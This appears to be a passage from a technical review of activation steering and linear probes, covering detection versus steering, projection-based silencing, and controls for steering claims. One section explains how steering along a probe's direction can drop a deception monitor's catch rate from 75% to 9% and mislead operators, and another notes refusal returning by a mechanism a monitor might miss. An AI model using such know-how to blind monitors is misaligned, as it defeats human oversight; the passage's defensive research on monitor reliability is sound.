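The post states that all the directions also detected the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but it gives 0.49 for the mean difference in Mistral, so that direction failed at detection as well. The clearest examples of the gap between detection and steering are Gemma's mean difference and the sycophancy direction from logistic regression.

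The post's explanation is that a mean difference is the best linear classifier only if both classes have the same covariance. Otherwise, it can mix the direction that matters with something that accompanies the behaviour, such as formality. The condition is actually stricter, because even when both classes share a covariance Σ, the best direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which in general matches the mean difference only if the spread is equal in all directions. The researcher removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and recomputed Gemma's mean difference. Projecting out the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

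A two-coordinate example shows how such a failure could arise. In this example, later layers use only the first coordinate, and the second reflects style. The mean activation is (0, 0) on harmless prompts and (1, 3) on harmful ones, so the mean difference is (1, 3), which is mostly style. Subtracting this difference steers the model because it lowers the first coordinate by 1. But a harmful prompt written in a harmless style has activation (1, 0). Projecting out the mean difference changes that activation to (0.9, −0.3), which leaves 90% of the signal that the model uses.

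But on prompts like those used to compute the direction, the same projection takes (1, 3) to (0, 0) and removes the signal completely. Mixing in style therefore explains a failure only if style and behaviour vary separately in the test prompts or in the tokens of the reply. The missing baseline may also matter. If the means were (0, −10) and (1, −7), projecting out (1, 3) would move both to (3, −1). This would raise the first coordinate from 1 to 3 on harmful prompts, and the model would refuse more.

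Successful silencing does not prove that the model uses a direction, although the post treats it as proof. Suppose that the activation is (0, s), where s is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that later layers again read only the first coordinate, so the model never uses s. The direction (1, 1) detects s perfectly and steers the output through the first coordinate. Projecting it out turns (0, s) into (−s/2, s/2), which also changes the output. Detection, steering and silencing all succeed even though the model does not use the information that the probe reads. Showing that the component's natural output has the same effect when moved into another prompt would help to rule this out.

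A failed attempt at silencing is also inconclusive, because other parts of the model may restore or replace what the projection removed. Glass and colleagues saw a version of this during fine-tuning. They removed a refusal direction from the weights of three Llama models, which reduced the refusal rate from 96–98% to 1–8%. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the models refused 45–63% of the time, although fine-tuning restored only about 0.4% of the weight edit on average across all the experiments. The models were refusing by another mechanism, which a monitor that read only the original direction would probably have missed.

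### What steering does to a monitor's score

If an operator adds αv at the layer that a probe reads, every score moves by α(w·v), whatever the message contains and however the steering affects the model's behaviour. A model update that added the same vector would shift the scores by the same amount. Torop and colleagues call this "spoofing" the concept. Their inverted vectors raise a concept's score in the head where they are added but make the model express that concept less.

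Steering is most dangerous when it subtracts the direction that the monitor reads. Suppose a probe catches 75% of deceptive messages at a 1% false-positive rate, as in the example with a gap of three standard deviations, and the operator subtracts enough of w to lower every score by two standard deviations. If the model deceives as often as before, the monitor now catches only 9% of deceptive messages and raises almost no false alarms. The operator sees far fewer alarms and may conclude that the steering has made the model honest.

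At the layer where the vector is added, the operator can correct the score exactly by subtracting α(w·v) or by reading the activation just before that addition. At later layers, the shift varies between inputs, so the operator has to set a new threshold using replies the model writes with steering on.

Projecting a direction out, or setting it to a baseline, damages a monitor more than adding a constant vector does. In the worked table, a probe with weights (1, 0) scores the two inputs at 7 and 9. Addition raises these scores to 11 and 13, and a new threshold can correct for the shift. Setting the direction to "absent" gives both inputs a score of 6, so no threshold can separate them.

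Steered examples are also risky as training data for a probe. *Steering Awareness* (2025) gives a formula for how easily a linear detector can notice the vector itself. If the activations have covariance Σ, the distance between steered and unsteered scores, in standard deviations, is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

For a vector of length one along a direction in which the activations have a standard deviation of σ, this is at least α/σ, and it can be larger when the coordinates are correlated. At α = 4σ, a probe can therefore distinguish steered from unsteered activations with an AUROC of about 0.998 or more. If a developer trains a probe to distinguish deceptive replies produced by steering from honest replies produced without it, the probe could end up detecting v. The developer can avoid this by running both sets of replies through the unsteered model and training the probe on those activations.

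### Controls for a steering claim

The usual control for the size of a steering vector is a random vector of the same length, as it is when moving activations between prompts. Galeone and colleagues used 100 of them when they steered Gemma away from putting code marks around its answers. The chosen vector worked on every query and none of the random ones did, which puts the share of random vectors that would work below about 3% with 95% confidence. Random directions can still have an effect. In *Angular Steering* (2025), rotating activations within random planes had little or no effect in five of six models but a larger effect in the sixth. If the size of the steering varies between tokens, the control should match it at each position, as in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026).

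Random vectors are still a weak comparison. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction, so it will mostly miss the few directions along which activations vary strongly. A harder test is the difference between the mean activations on two unrelated sets of prompts, scaled to the same length as the steering vector. The emergent-misalignment experiments used the vectors from fine-tuning on secure code for this purpose.

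A control should also match the baseline. If the steering vector is an uncentred average, the researcher can instead add the average vector for general text, scaled to the same length. In the story example, this would be (10, 0, 0). If it changed the text as much as the sports vector did, genre would not be the cause. With affine editing, the natural comparison is between setting the direction to "absent" and to "present". Both remove the same variation, so any difference in behaviour comes from the constant.

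Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates these two changes by comparing methods that give activations the same angle to the concept direction but different lengths. If restoring the original length removes the steering effect, the effect depended on the change in length.

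None of these controls shows whether a constant is enough. For that, the researcher needs an alternative that can depend on the input. Wu and colleagues describe one, LoReFT, which for a single direction r of length one and strength one becomes

h′ = h + (p·h + β − r·h)r,

where training chooses p, β and r. If p = r, this adds the constant vector βr. If p is zero, it sets the component along r to β. Any other p makes the new component depend on the input in a different way. A researcher can train the constant and input-dependent versions on the same data and compare them on new prompts. A large advantage for the input-dependent version suggests that the behaviour needs information that a constant cannot supply at that layer, as in the late-layer experiments of Cai and colleagues.

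The input-dependent version adds a different amount of r to each prompt, perhaps 1 to one and 7 to another. Any advantage it has could come from its extra parameters, so the researcher should also shuffle the amounts, giving each prompt the amount meant for a different one. This keeps the average and the spread but breaks the link with the input. If performance stays the same, the variation carried no useful information, and adding the average of 4 to every prompt would probably have worked as well.
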